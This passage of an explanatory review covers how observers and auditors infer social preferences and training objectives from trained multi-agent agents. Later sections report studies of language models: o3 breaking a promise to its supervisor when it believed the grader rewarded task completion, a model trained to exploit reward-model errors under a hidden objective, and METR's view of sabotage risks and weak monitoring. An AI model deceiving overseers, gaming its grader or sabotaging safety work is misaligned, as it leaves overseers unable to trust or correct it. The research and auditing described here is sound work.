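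The model assumes that the weight is linear and the same for every partner. The Fehr-Schmidt penalty violates both assumptions. Against a cooperator, the inequity-averse player with both weights at 0.6 values cooperating 1 point above defecting, which corresponds to a prosocial weight of 1. Against a defector, it values cooperating 4 points below defecting, which corresponds to a prosocial weight of −0.75.

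If the partner cooperates half the time and the player must choose without knowing the partner's move, the two values average to −1.5. A selfish player would lose 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator and 1 by cooperating with a defector, which also averages to −1.5. An observer fitting a linear model to this pairing would estimate a weight of exactly zero, even though the player's reward includes a strong fairness term.

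When Mohamed and colleagues put inequity aversion in the update rule, the weight an agent placed on another agent's score likewise switched from positive to negative once it fell behind that agent. The reciprocal agents described earlier change how they treat a partner depending on how that partner has behaved. An observer who averages over such changes may get a number that doesn't describe the agent's behaviour in any situation. Many of these terms also depend on past rewards, so an agent can act differently at two moments that look identical on the map, and the observer needs to include that history in the state to tell them apart.

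Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that agents know one another's own parts. They consider this reasonable for agents that are familiar with each other, and note that behaviour would otherwise change as the agents learned more. The agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained don't meet this assumption, because each judges the others by its own reward. Suppose an agent gets 2 points from an apple, its partner gets only 1, and each puts an altruism weight of 0.5 on the other. The first agent counts its partner's apple as $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ point, so an observer who knows the partner's true reward would estimate a weight of 1. For the partner, the observer would estimate 0.25, even though the designers gave both agents the same weight.

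The influence bonus is harder to detect because it can look like noise. In a quantal response equilibrium, agents behave as if they earned $1/b$ points for each nat of entropy in their own choices. When a partner copies an agent's last move, the agent's expected influence bonus equals the entropy of its own choices. An agent that makes no mistakes but earns this bonus with a weight of 1 would therefore look like an agent with $b = 1$ and no social term. An observer would attribute its occasional defections to mistakes, although they earn it reward.

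A prosocial weight can look like noise too. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rank condition for recovering rewards in two-player zero-sum games, assuming that the observer knows the noise level. In such a game, a weight of $w$ on the opponent's reward multiplies all of a player's rewards by $1 - w$. A weight of 0.5 halves them, so the player makes more mistakes, just as if $b$ were half as large. An observer who didn't know the noise level couldn't tell a prosocial weight from a lower $b$.

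Finally, the agents have to play close to an equilibrium, which they may not do if they are still learning or have settled into a poor routine. Villin and Dimitrakakis's best method allows for some departures, but it still favours rewards under which the observed policies are closer to optimal. For example, in the Harvest games where low earners stopped moving, an observer using it could infer that those agents disliked apples.

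Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, offer a way to relax this requirement for single agents. The observer sets a limit on how far each agent might fall short of the best possible result and keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits. Each additional agent can only shrink this set. But someone has to supply the limits, and setting one too low can exclude the true reward.

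### An application to foraging mice

Researchers who study animals usually have a fixed set of recordings and no simulator in which to test a candidate reward. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. The method describes each state by a set of learned features and assumes that an agent's reward is a weighted sum of them. For each action, it estimates the features the agent can expect to encounter later, averaging over what the other agents usually do. It then looks for weights that make the recorded actions score higher than alternatives.

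Zhang and colleagues aim to find one reward compatible with the behaviour, and they don't claim that it is the true one. Their simulations show that good performance is weak evidence that the recovered reward is correct. In a game where two players collect gems separately or together, policies based on the recovered rewards earned 3.98 points on average, more than the 3.34 earned by the players in the recordings, but the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was only about 0.65.

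The method was applied to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to obtain a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become a leader and the other a follower. The leader's recovered reward depended mainly on its own location, while the follower's increased strongly when the two were close together. The difference at close range was statistically significant (P = 0.026), but the sample was only five pairs.

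Zhang and colleagues conclude that the follower is motivated to stay close to the leader. This doesn't show that it values the leader's company or success. Even a selfish mouse had a reason to follow, since the mice received a reward only if they were in the same place. The two explanations may also be hard to separate with this method, which limited the reward to separate contributions from each mouse's position and the distance between them. Those contributions can't fully express a rule that rewards the mice only when both are in a particular zone, so the estimated reward for closeness may partly reflect that rule. Zhang and colleagues add that estimates for situations the mice rarely encountered depend heavily on the method's assumptions.

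### A weight does not reveal its origin

Suppose an observer could recover an agent's prosocial weight exactly and found that it was 0.8. A designer might have written that weight into the training reward, an evolutionary search might have produced it, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, or the update rule might have given weight to a partner's success while the reward stayed selfish.

The weight could also come from the rules of the game. If a game credited each player with 0.8 points for every apple that its partner ate, an agent trained only on the environment reward would behave as if it had a prosocial weight of 0.8. The observer's estimate would correctly describe what the agent pursues, but no designer would have added a social term.

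The reverse can also happen. A designer who wanted a clean river might give each agent 1 point for every patch of waste it removed. The method would assign this bonus to the agent's own part, because it depends only on the state and the agent's own action. The estimated weight on others would be zero, even though the designer had rewarded behaviour that looks altruistic.

Observing agents with different groups of partners can help separate the part of their reward that concerns themselves from the weight they place on others. It can't settle which parts of the reward came from the environment and which the designer added, because agents with the same total reward can behave identically in every group, whatever the source of that reward. Tracing the source requires evidence about training, such as the reward code or an experiment that changes a term and retrains the agents.

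## Tests that separate a learned preference from the added term

Removing the fairness penalty after training can't show what the agents in Cleanup prefer, because they would keep cleaning either way. A policy turns observations into actions, and the reward is normally not one of the observations. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for agents that reward or penalise one another, in which the modified reward is part of the data the algorithm uses to update the policy. The agents with evolved reward networks are an exception, because they received their latest bonus as an input.

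Three explanations of the cleaning therefore survive this test. The agent may pursue what the social term rewarded, such as equal rewards, by whatever means are available. It may have a habit that the term once reinforced, such as heading for the river whenever the water looks brown. Or cleaning may be a strategy that earns the agent more environment reward, for instance because its partners would otherwise retaliate. Other tests can tell these apart:

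| Test | Pursuit | Habit | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the term and stop learning | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Delete the term and keep training | Stops if cooperating is costly | Stops if cooperating is costly | Cooperates |
| Train new agents without the term | No cooperation | No cooperation | Cooperation can reappear |
| Make helping useless to everyone | Stops | Continues | Stops |
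| Pair the agent with a partner it knows will always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Set a preference that the policy takes as input to zero | Acts selfishly | Cooperates | Cooperates where it pays |

Further training separates strategy from the other two explanations. To separate pursuit from habit, the experimenter has to change what the behaviour achieves in a way the agent can observe. If the value of an apple rises from 1 to 5 in the code but the apples look the same, a policy that has stopped learning will not respond. Changing the agent's partners avoids this problem because the agent can observe what they do. The three probes in the worked example assumed players who know their situation and work out the best action, which a trained agent may not do.

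### Why the learned goal can differ from the reward

The same reward can teach an agent to pursue the intended goal or to follow a habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent still acts competently in a new situation but towards a goal other than the rewarded one. Both goals had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour the intended one.

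In a social example from *Value Internalization*, one agent can pick up a boulder that blocks another agent's path to a green square. The designers rewarded the helper when the other agent reached the square. The paper notes that rewarding the helper as soon as it moves the boulder might seem more natural, but a simple learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal. If a boulder always blocks the path, both rewards lead to the same helpful behaviour. A map with the boulder off to one side would distinguish the two learned goals, because only an agent whose goal was to move boulders would still move it.

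### Continuing to train after removal

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, removed the added rewards and let the agents keep learning. A separate planning agent watched two learners and gave each up to 3 points of extra reward or punishment to raise their total environment reward. Each learner's policy was a single probability of cooperating, so it could not remember or retaliate. In all three games, each learner received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A learner that defected against a cooperator received 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3.5 in Chicken and 2 in the Stag Hunt. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

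| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 episodes without added rewards | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| 4,000 episodes with added rewards | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Another 4,000 episodes after removal | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation collapsed without the added rewards. In Chicken, the runs varied widely, and longer training might have lowered the cooperation rate further because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation survived because hunting is the best reply to a partner who hunts, yet agents that never received the added rewards almost never learned to hunt together. Training new agents without the added rewards therefore shows that those rewards produced the cooperation, and continuing to train the original agents without them shows that the cooperation no longer depends on them.

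The amount of reward the planning agent adds is a poor guide to this dependence. Once the learners mostly cooperated, the agent stopped rewarding cooperation and instead punished defection, which had become rare, so the amount fell towards zero. Records from late in the first phase of the prisoner's dilemma would have shown almost no added reward, yet cooperation collapsed soon afterwards, when that reward was removed.

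Some designers remove an added term gradually. Forbes and colleagues' method, PIES, shrinks the term's weight to zero during training, so that the agent ends up learning from the environment reward alone. They note the drawback that the term cannot help the agent learn once it is gone. A designer who fades out a social term has also run a removal test, provided that training then continues long enough for the agent to unlearn cooperation that lowers its own reward. Cooperation measured just after the weight reaches zero may only be left over from training with the term.

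An experiment can also fail to remove the social term completely. In the boulder game, some agents in *Value Internalization* had a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, ordinary agents unlearned helping, but agents with this network kept helping on new maps as they continued to train. The network was supplying the social reward that the caregiver had stopped giving, so the training reward still contained a social term. Going by the table above, a reader would mistake this helping for a strategy that increases the environment reward.

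The copy can be inaccurate. In a navigation task, the researchers trained such a network on a twelfth of the usual data. The agent then earned more and more internal reward by moving in loops, and reached the caregiver's goal less often.

### Training new agents without the term

When new agents train without the social term, how they cooperate matters as well as whether they do. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) compared agents that kept their own rewards with agents that received a share of one another's. Players that kept their own rewards cleaned the river until apples appeared, left to eat, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples growing. After training with shared rewards, one player cleaned full-time and ate nothing, and its reward came from its share of the others' apples. Both groups cleaned, so checking only whether anyone cleaned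 would not have distinguished them.

Changing who receives a bonus can be more informative than deleting it, because the total reward stays the same. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) did this in a kitchen where only one chef could supply ingredients. When both chefs shared the credit for intermediate steps, they learned to cooperate. When only the chef who acted received the credit, the team's return fell to 0.4, and the supplier's usable ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The supplier's apparent helpfulness depended on its share of the credit.

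If cooperation doesn't reappear, the new agents may have failed to learn a strategy that would have earned them more reward. In *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of social dilemmas for testing learning agents, good outcomes required some reward sharing in every environment. That result alone doesn't show whether selfish agents had no reason to cooperate or never discovered how. The delay experiment with the inequality penalty raised the same doubt, since a prompt penalty also made the consequences of overharvesting easier to learn.

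Other training settings can also change how much agents cooperate. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents cooperated less the more they explored, and the decline was steeper with harsher payoffs. Weis and colleagues got either cooperation or defection from the same selfish reward by varying the training partners. A fair comparison therefore keeps the exploration, the partners and the length of training the same, and changes only the social term.

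### Changing the payoffs

Altmann and colleagues studied agents that keep learning while the environment reward changes. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent receives −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for defecting on a cooperator and −3 for cooperating with a defector. Agents trained with LIO, an existing method in which agents learn how much to reward one another, cooperated at a high rate on these payoffs. Cooperation broke down when the researchers rescaled the payoffs, although the order of the four outcomes stayed the same.

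The learned incentives had been tied to the old payoff scale. Suppose a player receives a bonus of 2 for cooperating, which outweighs the 1 point it could gain by defecting on a cooperator. If all the payoffs become ten times as large but the bonus stays at 2, defecting gains 10, so the player would defect. An observer might think the player had lost a preference for cooperating, when only the relative size of the bonus had changed.

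An inequality penalty should not be sensitive to scale in this way. Defecting on a cooperator puts the player 3 points ahead, so a guilt weight of 1/3 cancels the gain of 1. If the payoffs are ten times as large, the lead is 30 and the gain is 10, so the threshold is still 1/3. Multiplying the payoffs could therefore help distinguish a fixed bonus from an inequality penalty. The experiment doesn't show whether this works with learning agents, because the inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate at either scale.

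Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, kept agents cooperating at both scales. Its agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so the incentives adjust automatically to the new payoffs. Their steady cooperation is evidence that the incentive still works, not that they have a preference that no longer depends on it.

### A preference that can be switched off

The experiments in Baker (2020), *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents a social preference as an input, which made it possible to switch the preference off without any retraining. During training, agent $i$ received a weighted average of everyone's environment rewards:

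$$u_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, r_j$$

At the start of each episode, the algorithm divided the agents into random groups. Within each group it drew reward-sharing weights between 0 and 1, then scaled them so that each agent's weights added up to 1. An agent alone in its group kept only its own reward. Each agent received the weights with random noise added, along with the noise level of its own information. The noise levels differed between agents, so an agent could have reliable information that it gained from its partner's success, but not about whether its partner gained in return. Baker expected this to make agents attend to their partners' behavior.

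In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 2, mutual defection 0, defecting on a cooperator 4 and cooperating with a defector −2. Cooperating thus costs a player 2 points and brings its partner 4, whatever the partner does. If the partner's reward has a share $a$ of the total weight, cooperation is the better choice in a single round when

$$4a \;\geq\; 2(1-a)$$

or $a \geq 1/3$. Two agents in the same group meet this condition three times in four, and they are in the same group in half the episodes. For any one agent, the training reward therefore favoured cooperating in a single round in about three episodes out of eight.

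Baker tested the agents with all sharing and noise set to zero, so each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff and could tell this from its inputs. Agents trained without sharing defected against each other, while agents trained with random sharing cooperated. Baker then paired the agents trained with random sharing with a partner that always defected and with one that always cooperated. They defected more often against the defector, so they had learned more than a habit of cooperating with everyone.

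Other versions of the training show which ingredients mattered:

| Training | Behaviour in the selfish game |
|---|---|
| Random sharing without noise | Less stable reciprocity |
| Both agents see the same noisy weights and noise levels | Mutual defection |
| Same noise levels, but different noisy weights | Cooperation, often even with a constant defector |
| Almost equal sharing within groups, without noise | Reciprocity never emerged |
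| No earlier versions of the policy among the partners | Much less stable reciprocity |

Sharing alone did not reliably produce reciprocity. Reciprocity also depended on the information each agent had about the relationship and on how varied its partners were.

No social term rewards reciprocity during the test. An agent that cooperates with a reciprocating partner earns 2 per round instead of 0, which is enough to explain the reciprocity as a strategy. The same strategy could also have increased an agent's reward during training, since in about half the two-player episodes that reward was only its own payoff. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, used a bonus that rewards an agent directly for returning help or harm.

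Yet the reciprocity comes from the other training episodes. Agents that played the same game without random sharing ended in mutual defection. Someone who read only the reward used in the test would find no social term in it and might call the cooperation spontaneous.

The test doesn't fully rule out habit. A selfish player that knew its partner would always cooperate would defect every time, for 4 points instead of 2. Baker's agents might have cooperated out of caution, because they couldn't tell whether a partner would retaliate unless they tried defecting. They might also have learned to copy their partner. A known last round would help to distinguish these explanations, but these agents had trained with episodes that ended at random and never saw how many rounds remained. Baker also mentions that agents in most environments did better when their inputs indicated high uncertainty, even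 though the weights they saw were exact and selfish. The payoffs were the same either way, so the agents were partly responding to the uncertainty itself.

In a three-player version, Baker kept one agent out of the game until the last round, then paired it with a player it had only watched. The agent defected more often if that player had defected against others. Agents trained without noise never learned to do this. Random sharing also raised the collective reward in Cleanup and Harvest, but the noise made no important difference in those games.

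The agents' behaviour in a survival game is a reason not to read these results as general goodwill. The game had enough food for only two of its three agents, and in some runs a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. The other two had formed an alliance and mostly kept it away from the food. Training had included only selfish and prosocial weights, never hostile ones.

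### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

Unlike the agents in Cleanup, a language model can have beliefs about what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards, and it can act on them even when it receives no reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

They measured this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy trained on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards completing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how models behave, so that the copies could not just imitate an example. The parties had to conflict because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's wishes tended to assume that the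 others agreed, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues compared two stages of an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
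|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87 per cent shows that the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. An observer who saw only the 9 per cent might conclude that the model preferred honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

Later versions might have absorbed the documents better. To check, the researchers also instilled beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and European law, but their choices among those three changed much less. Better absorption of the documents should have affected choices between every pair.

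Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right one. But a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model. A small lean towards the grader is therefore uncertain evidence, though the large change between early and late training is harder to dismiss.

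The measure also can't show why a model follows its grader. A model that values approval for its own sake would give the same result as one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. A designer could still use the method on a language model that shares fairly with others, by instilling opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards fairness.

A simpler test uses games with a known end. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents became steadily less altruistic as the end approached. The strategic explanation predicts this decline, because cooperation protects less future reward when less of the game remains.

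### People who play with computers

Experimental economists have long argued about the same inference in people. In a typical public-goods game, four players each receive 20 units and decide how many to contribute to the group. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so each unit returns 0.4 to the person who gave it. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should contribute nothing, yet many people contribute, perhaps because they care about the others or misunderstand the game.

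In a 2013 experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, some people played a public-goods game without knowing that anyone else was involved. They could put money into a "black box" that returned an amount set by a formula, and Live Science reported that they contributed about as much as people in the standard game. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people play with computers. The players divided into the same types as they did with humans, including people who matched others' contributions and seemed fair-minded. Those who misunderstood the game tended to contribute more. Matching a partner's contributions is weak evidence of fairness if people do the same with a computer.

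Critics objected that playing with computers or a black box is a different game, so people may behave differently for other reasons. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, responded by keeping the standard game and varying only the feedback. Among 616 participants, contributions fell faster, by 1.7 percentage points per round, when people saw their own earnings than when they saw what others had contributed. This suggests many were learning how to earn more rather than reacting to disappointing partners.

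Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training before they played. The participants then contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, which supports a role for social preferences. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 per cent of participants in the second of the two experiments still failed the comprehension question from the 2016 study. In another reply, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) also dispute Wang and colleagues' conclusion. Confusion alone cannot easily explain the higher contributions with humans, but it may still account for much of what people give.

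A computer partner is a good control only if no person benefits from its earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, social preferences mostly disappeared when the partner's earnings went to the machine or to no one, but according to the study, a machine partner doesn't always remove them.

For trained agents, the corresponding test is to remove the beneficiary. In the Dictate game, an experimenter could empty the right-hand room and see whether the agent on the left still sends its apples there. If it does, it is more likely acting out of habit. If it stops, it may have been pursuing equality, or it may not recognise a room without another agent in it. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter could leave the other agent in place but have the apples visibly disappear before they reach it.

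## What an auditor must know about the training objective

An auditor can empty the right-hand room in the Dictate game with only the trained agent and a copy of the game. Retraining agents without a social term also requires the training code, and the auditor can't tell which term to remove without knowing how the agents were trained. Most of this information is available only from the developer, so the auditor has to know what to ask for.

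### Facts to request

| Fact about the training | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The full reward code, with each weight at every stage of training | The agents never needed a social term, because late records contain almost no added reward |
| Smoothing, normalisation and clipping of rewards | A term with a small weight had a small effect |
| Discount factors of the learner and of any shaping | A shaping term couldn't have changed the best policy |
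| Terms in the update rule | Agents with a selfish reward had purely selfish training |
| Which agents had which terms | Selfish agents spared the apples out of restraint, when an envious neighbour was fining them |
| Partners met in training | The reward alone produced the agents' willingness to cooperate |
| How the developer chose weights, seeds and agents | A rare result is typical |
| Runs without the term | The term caused whatever the agents did |
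| Inputs to the policy | Deleting a bonus can't affect agents that have stopped learning |

An auditor can learn little from a weight without knowing how rewards are smoothed over time. If the running totals of reward keep 95 per cent of their value per step, the guilt weight of 0.05 cancels about 84 per cent of an apple's value for an agent that stays ahead. If the totals kept only half, the same weight would cancel about 10 per cent.

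Normalisation can change a weight even more. Many learning algorithms divide rewards by their typical size to keep updates stable. Dividing the whole training reward by one number leaves the balance between its parts unchanged, but dividing each part separately doesn't. Suppose the environment reward $r$ typically varies by 0.2 per step and the unweighted penalty $f$ by 0.01, with a weight of 0.05 in the code. After separate scaling, the agent learns from

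$$\frac{r}{0.2} + 0.05 \times \frac{f}{0.01} = 5r + 5f$$

The penalty now has an effective weight of 1, twenty times the number in the code.

Some developers also clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1. A fine that takes 50 points from its target under the rules of Cleanup would then count as a loss of 1, the same size as the reward for one apple. An auditor who knew only the rules might think an agent that ignored fines was defiant.

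When a trained model supplies the score, as often happens in language model training, the reward code may do little more than call that model. The auditor then also needs the scoring model and its instructions.

A developer can select for cooperation even if the reward doesn't favour it. Suppose selfish training produces a cooperative group one time in ten. A developer who trains 20 groups has an 88 per cent chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of getting at least one cooperative group, and may publish only that group. Its reward code would contain no social term, but the developer would have picked it for cooperating. An auditor therefore also needs to know about the discarded runs. Published research involves similar choices. Jaques and colleagues, for example, reported results from their best settings.

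### Two Cleanup populations with the same logs

In a hypothetical audit, a lab gives the auditor recordings of 200 Cleanup episodes from each of two populations, A and B. In both populations, two agents in every group of five do nearly all the cleaning. Those two eat about 80 apples each per episode, and the other three eat about 150 each. The auditor compares the agents' movements, cleaning and harvests, and finds no difference between the populations beyond what chance would produce.

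The cleaners seem to give up 70 apples each. But that figure compares a cleaner with an eater, and what matters is how many apples the cleaner itself would have eaten if it had stopped cleaning. If the river would have clogged, it might have eaten only 50, in which case cleaning gained it 30 apples. If the other cleaner would have done the extra work, it might have eaten 150. No cleaner stopped in the recordings, so the auditor can't tell which is true and can't yet call the cleaning a sacrifice. For both populations, the strongest justified sentence is:

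> On this map and with these partners, two agents in each group regularly cleaned the river and ate about half as many apples as the others.

The lab then opens its training code. Every agent in population A had a guilt penalty with a weight of 0.05 throughout training, applied to running totals that kept 95 per cent of their value per step. The agents in population B learned from apples and fines alone, and their update rule gave no weight to other agents' success. The lab trained only one population of each kind, so it did not pick B from a larger number.

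The auditor might now conclude that the penalty produced the cleaning in A. The opposite argument is also tempting: B cleans without a penalty, so A would have done so too. That would be reasonable if the two populations had trained identically apart from the penalty, because B would then be a run of A's training without the term. But the configuration files show another difference. The agents in A trained in fixed groups of five, whereas those in B met varied partners, including scripted ones that stopped cleaning when others did. At this stage, the auditor can write:

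Training penalised the agents in Population A for being ahead. They clean, but it is unknown whether the penalty is the reason. The agents in Population B also clean, although neither their reward nor their update rule gave weight to other agents' outcomes.

Finally, the lab trains ten new groups under each of three conditions, keeping everything else the same.

| Reward | Partners in training | Runs with regular cleaning |
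|---|---|---|
| Environment reward and guilt penalty, as in A | Fixed group | 9 of 10 |
| Environment reward only, as in B | Varied | 8 of 10 |
| Environment reward only | Fixed group | 1 of 10 |

The last row serves as a control for both populations, since it differs from A only in the penalty and from B only in the partners. If the penalty had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 9 against 1 would occur about once in a thousand such comparisons. For the 8 against 1 in the comparison with B, the figure is about five in a thousand. The auditor can now write:

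The guilt penalty makes regular cleaning much more likely when agents train in fixed groups, so population A would probably not have learned to clean without it. Agents can learn to clean without any social term, as in population B, but they rarely do unless they train with varied partners.

The conclusion about population A is only probable, because one group in ten learned to clean without the penalty and population A might have done so too. The auditor also can't yet say what either population is trying to achieve, since cleaning could be a habit in both. To find out, the auditor would have to change the agents' partners or the effects of cleaning.

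### Evidence that access matters

Language models are harder to audit than agents in Cleanup, because their training data and scoring rules are much larger. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had trained into a model. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing errors made by reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One invented error was scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors that this second stage had never rewarded, apparently because it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

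Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helped, and the teams may have differed in skill. But the result is consistent with the Cleanup example, where recordings alone couldn't distinguish the two populations.

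The experiment also shows that an auditor can't rely on a list of rewarded behaviours, because it would have missed the errors that the model exploited without being rewarded for it. The auditors had to find the common reason behind the behaviours, and the training documents were useful evidence of it.

In a review published in October 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined part of an internal risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR agreed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. After reading the unpublished version, METR also judged that two ways of sabotaging safety research were riskier, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public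 information suggested. The extra access changed the auditors' view of specific risks but not their overall conclusion.

### What developers have to document

European law already requires some developers to document their AI's objectives. Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, must describe the training process, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The detail required is "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". *Annex IV* requires documentation of "what the system is designed to optimise for" for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

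An auditor couldn't rely on this phrase to get the reward code. A developer who judged Cleanup groups by collective return, as Hughes and colleagues partly did, could answer that the system was designed to optimise collective return. That would fairly describe the designers' goal but omit the inequality penalty that changed the agents' behaviour. Both annexes also include the relevance of the different parameters. A strict regulator might read this as covering reward weights, though the wording doesn't explicitly include weights, schedules or discarded runs.

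The two annexes differ in legal status. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their providers followed a year later. The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027. In May 2026, the compliance guide *Technical documentation (Annex IV)* still described the proposal as under negotiation, so anyone relying on Annex IV should check which date applies. The Commission has also proposed letting somewhat larger companies use the simplified technical documentation now available to small and medium-sized ones.

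Even complete documentation may not reach an outside auditor. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, providers of general-purpose models must supply it to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request. The EU AI Act doesn't require them to publish it. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, which would normally include agents trained to play Cleanup.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) make a voluntary proposal that comes closer to what an auditor of learning agents needs. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, they suggest that developers keep a document recording what a system optimises, the assumptions behind that choice and how both change over time. They point out that the same traffic model will recommend different routes depending on whether it optimises arrival time or fuel consumption. Their example reports cover the chatbot BlenderBot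 3, the game-playing system MuZero, film recommendations and traffic control.

Gilbert and colleagues contrast Reward Reports with Model Cards. A Model Card is a short document that describes a trained model and its performance, but it doesn't explain why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected from it or what evidence would prove them wrong. Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to consider feasible alternative objectives. For a Cleanup population, a Reward Report could explain why the designers chose a guilt penalty over a prosocial weight and what happened when they changed it. The policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes writing these reports early enough for the people affected to discuss the objective before deployment.

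A report in words would still have to come with the code, because an auditor can't tell from a phrase such as "a social value orientation of 45 degrees" which formula the developer used. Keeping the report up to date would help with changing weights, provided the developer recorded each change as it happened.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, much as the auditor in the Cleanup example tested each sentence against more evidence.

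Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members' access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's in-house risk assessors. 春夏冬 lists exceptions that include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. Reward functions are not among these examples, so METR can probably inspect them, but Anthropic's published terms don't explicitly promise this.

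In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of the resources it offers, depending on what each assessment needs. They include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Reward functions aren't on this list either, although the source code could contain them.

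Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its assignment at OpenAI, which comes closest to an audit of the training objective. Six evaluators will spend four months there, and one of their four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control. They will receive checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes made during training. METR will use checkpoints and recorded behaviour to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

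Checkpoints are useful because a social term may fade before training ends, as the added rewards did in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives other reasons to test more than the final version, including that serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally before release.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has narrower access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's alignment tests using a handful of models and many transcripts. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements as a whole fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

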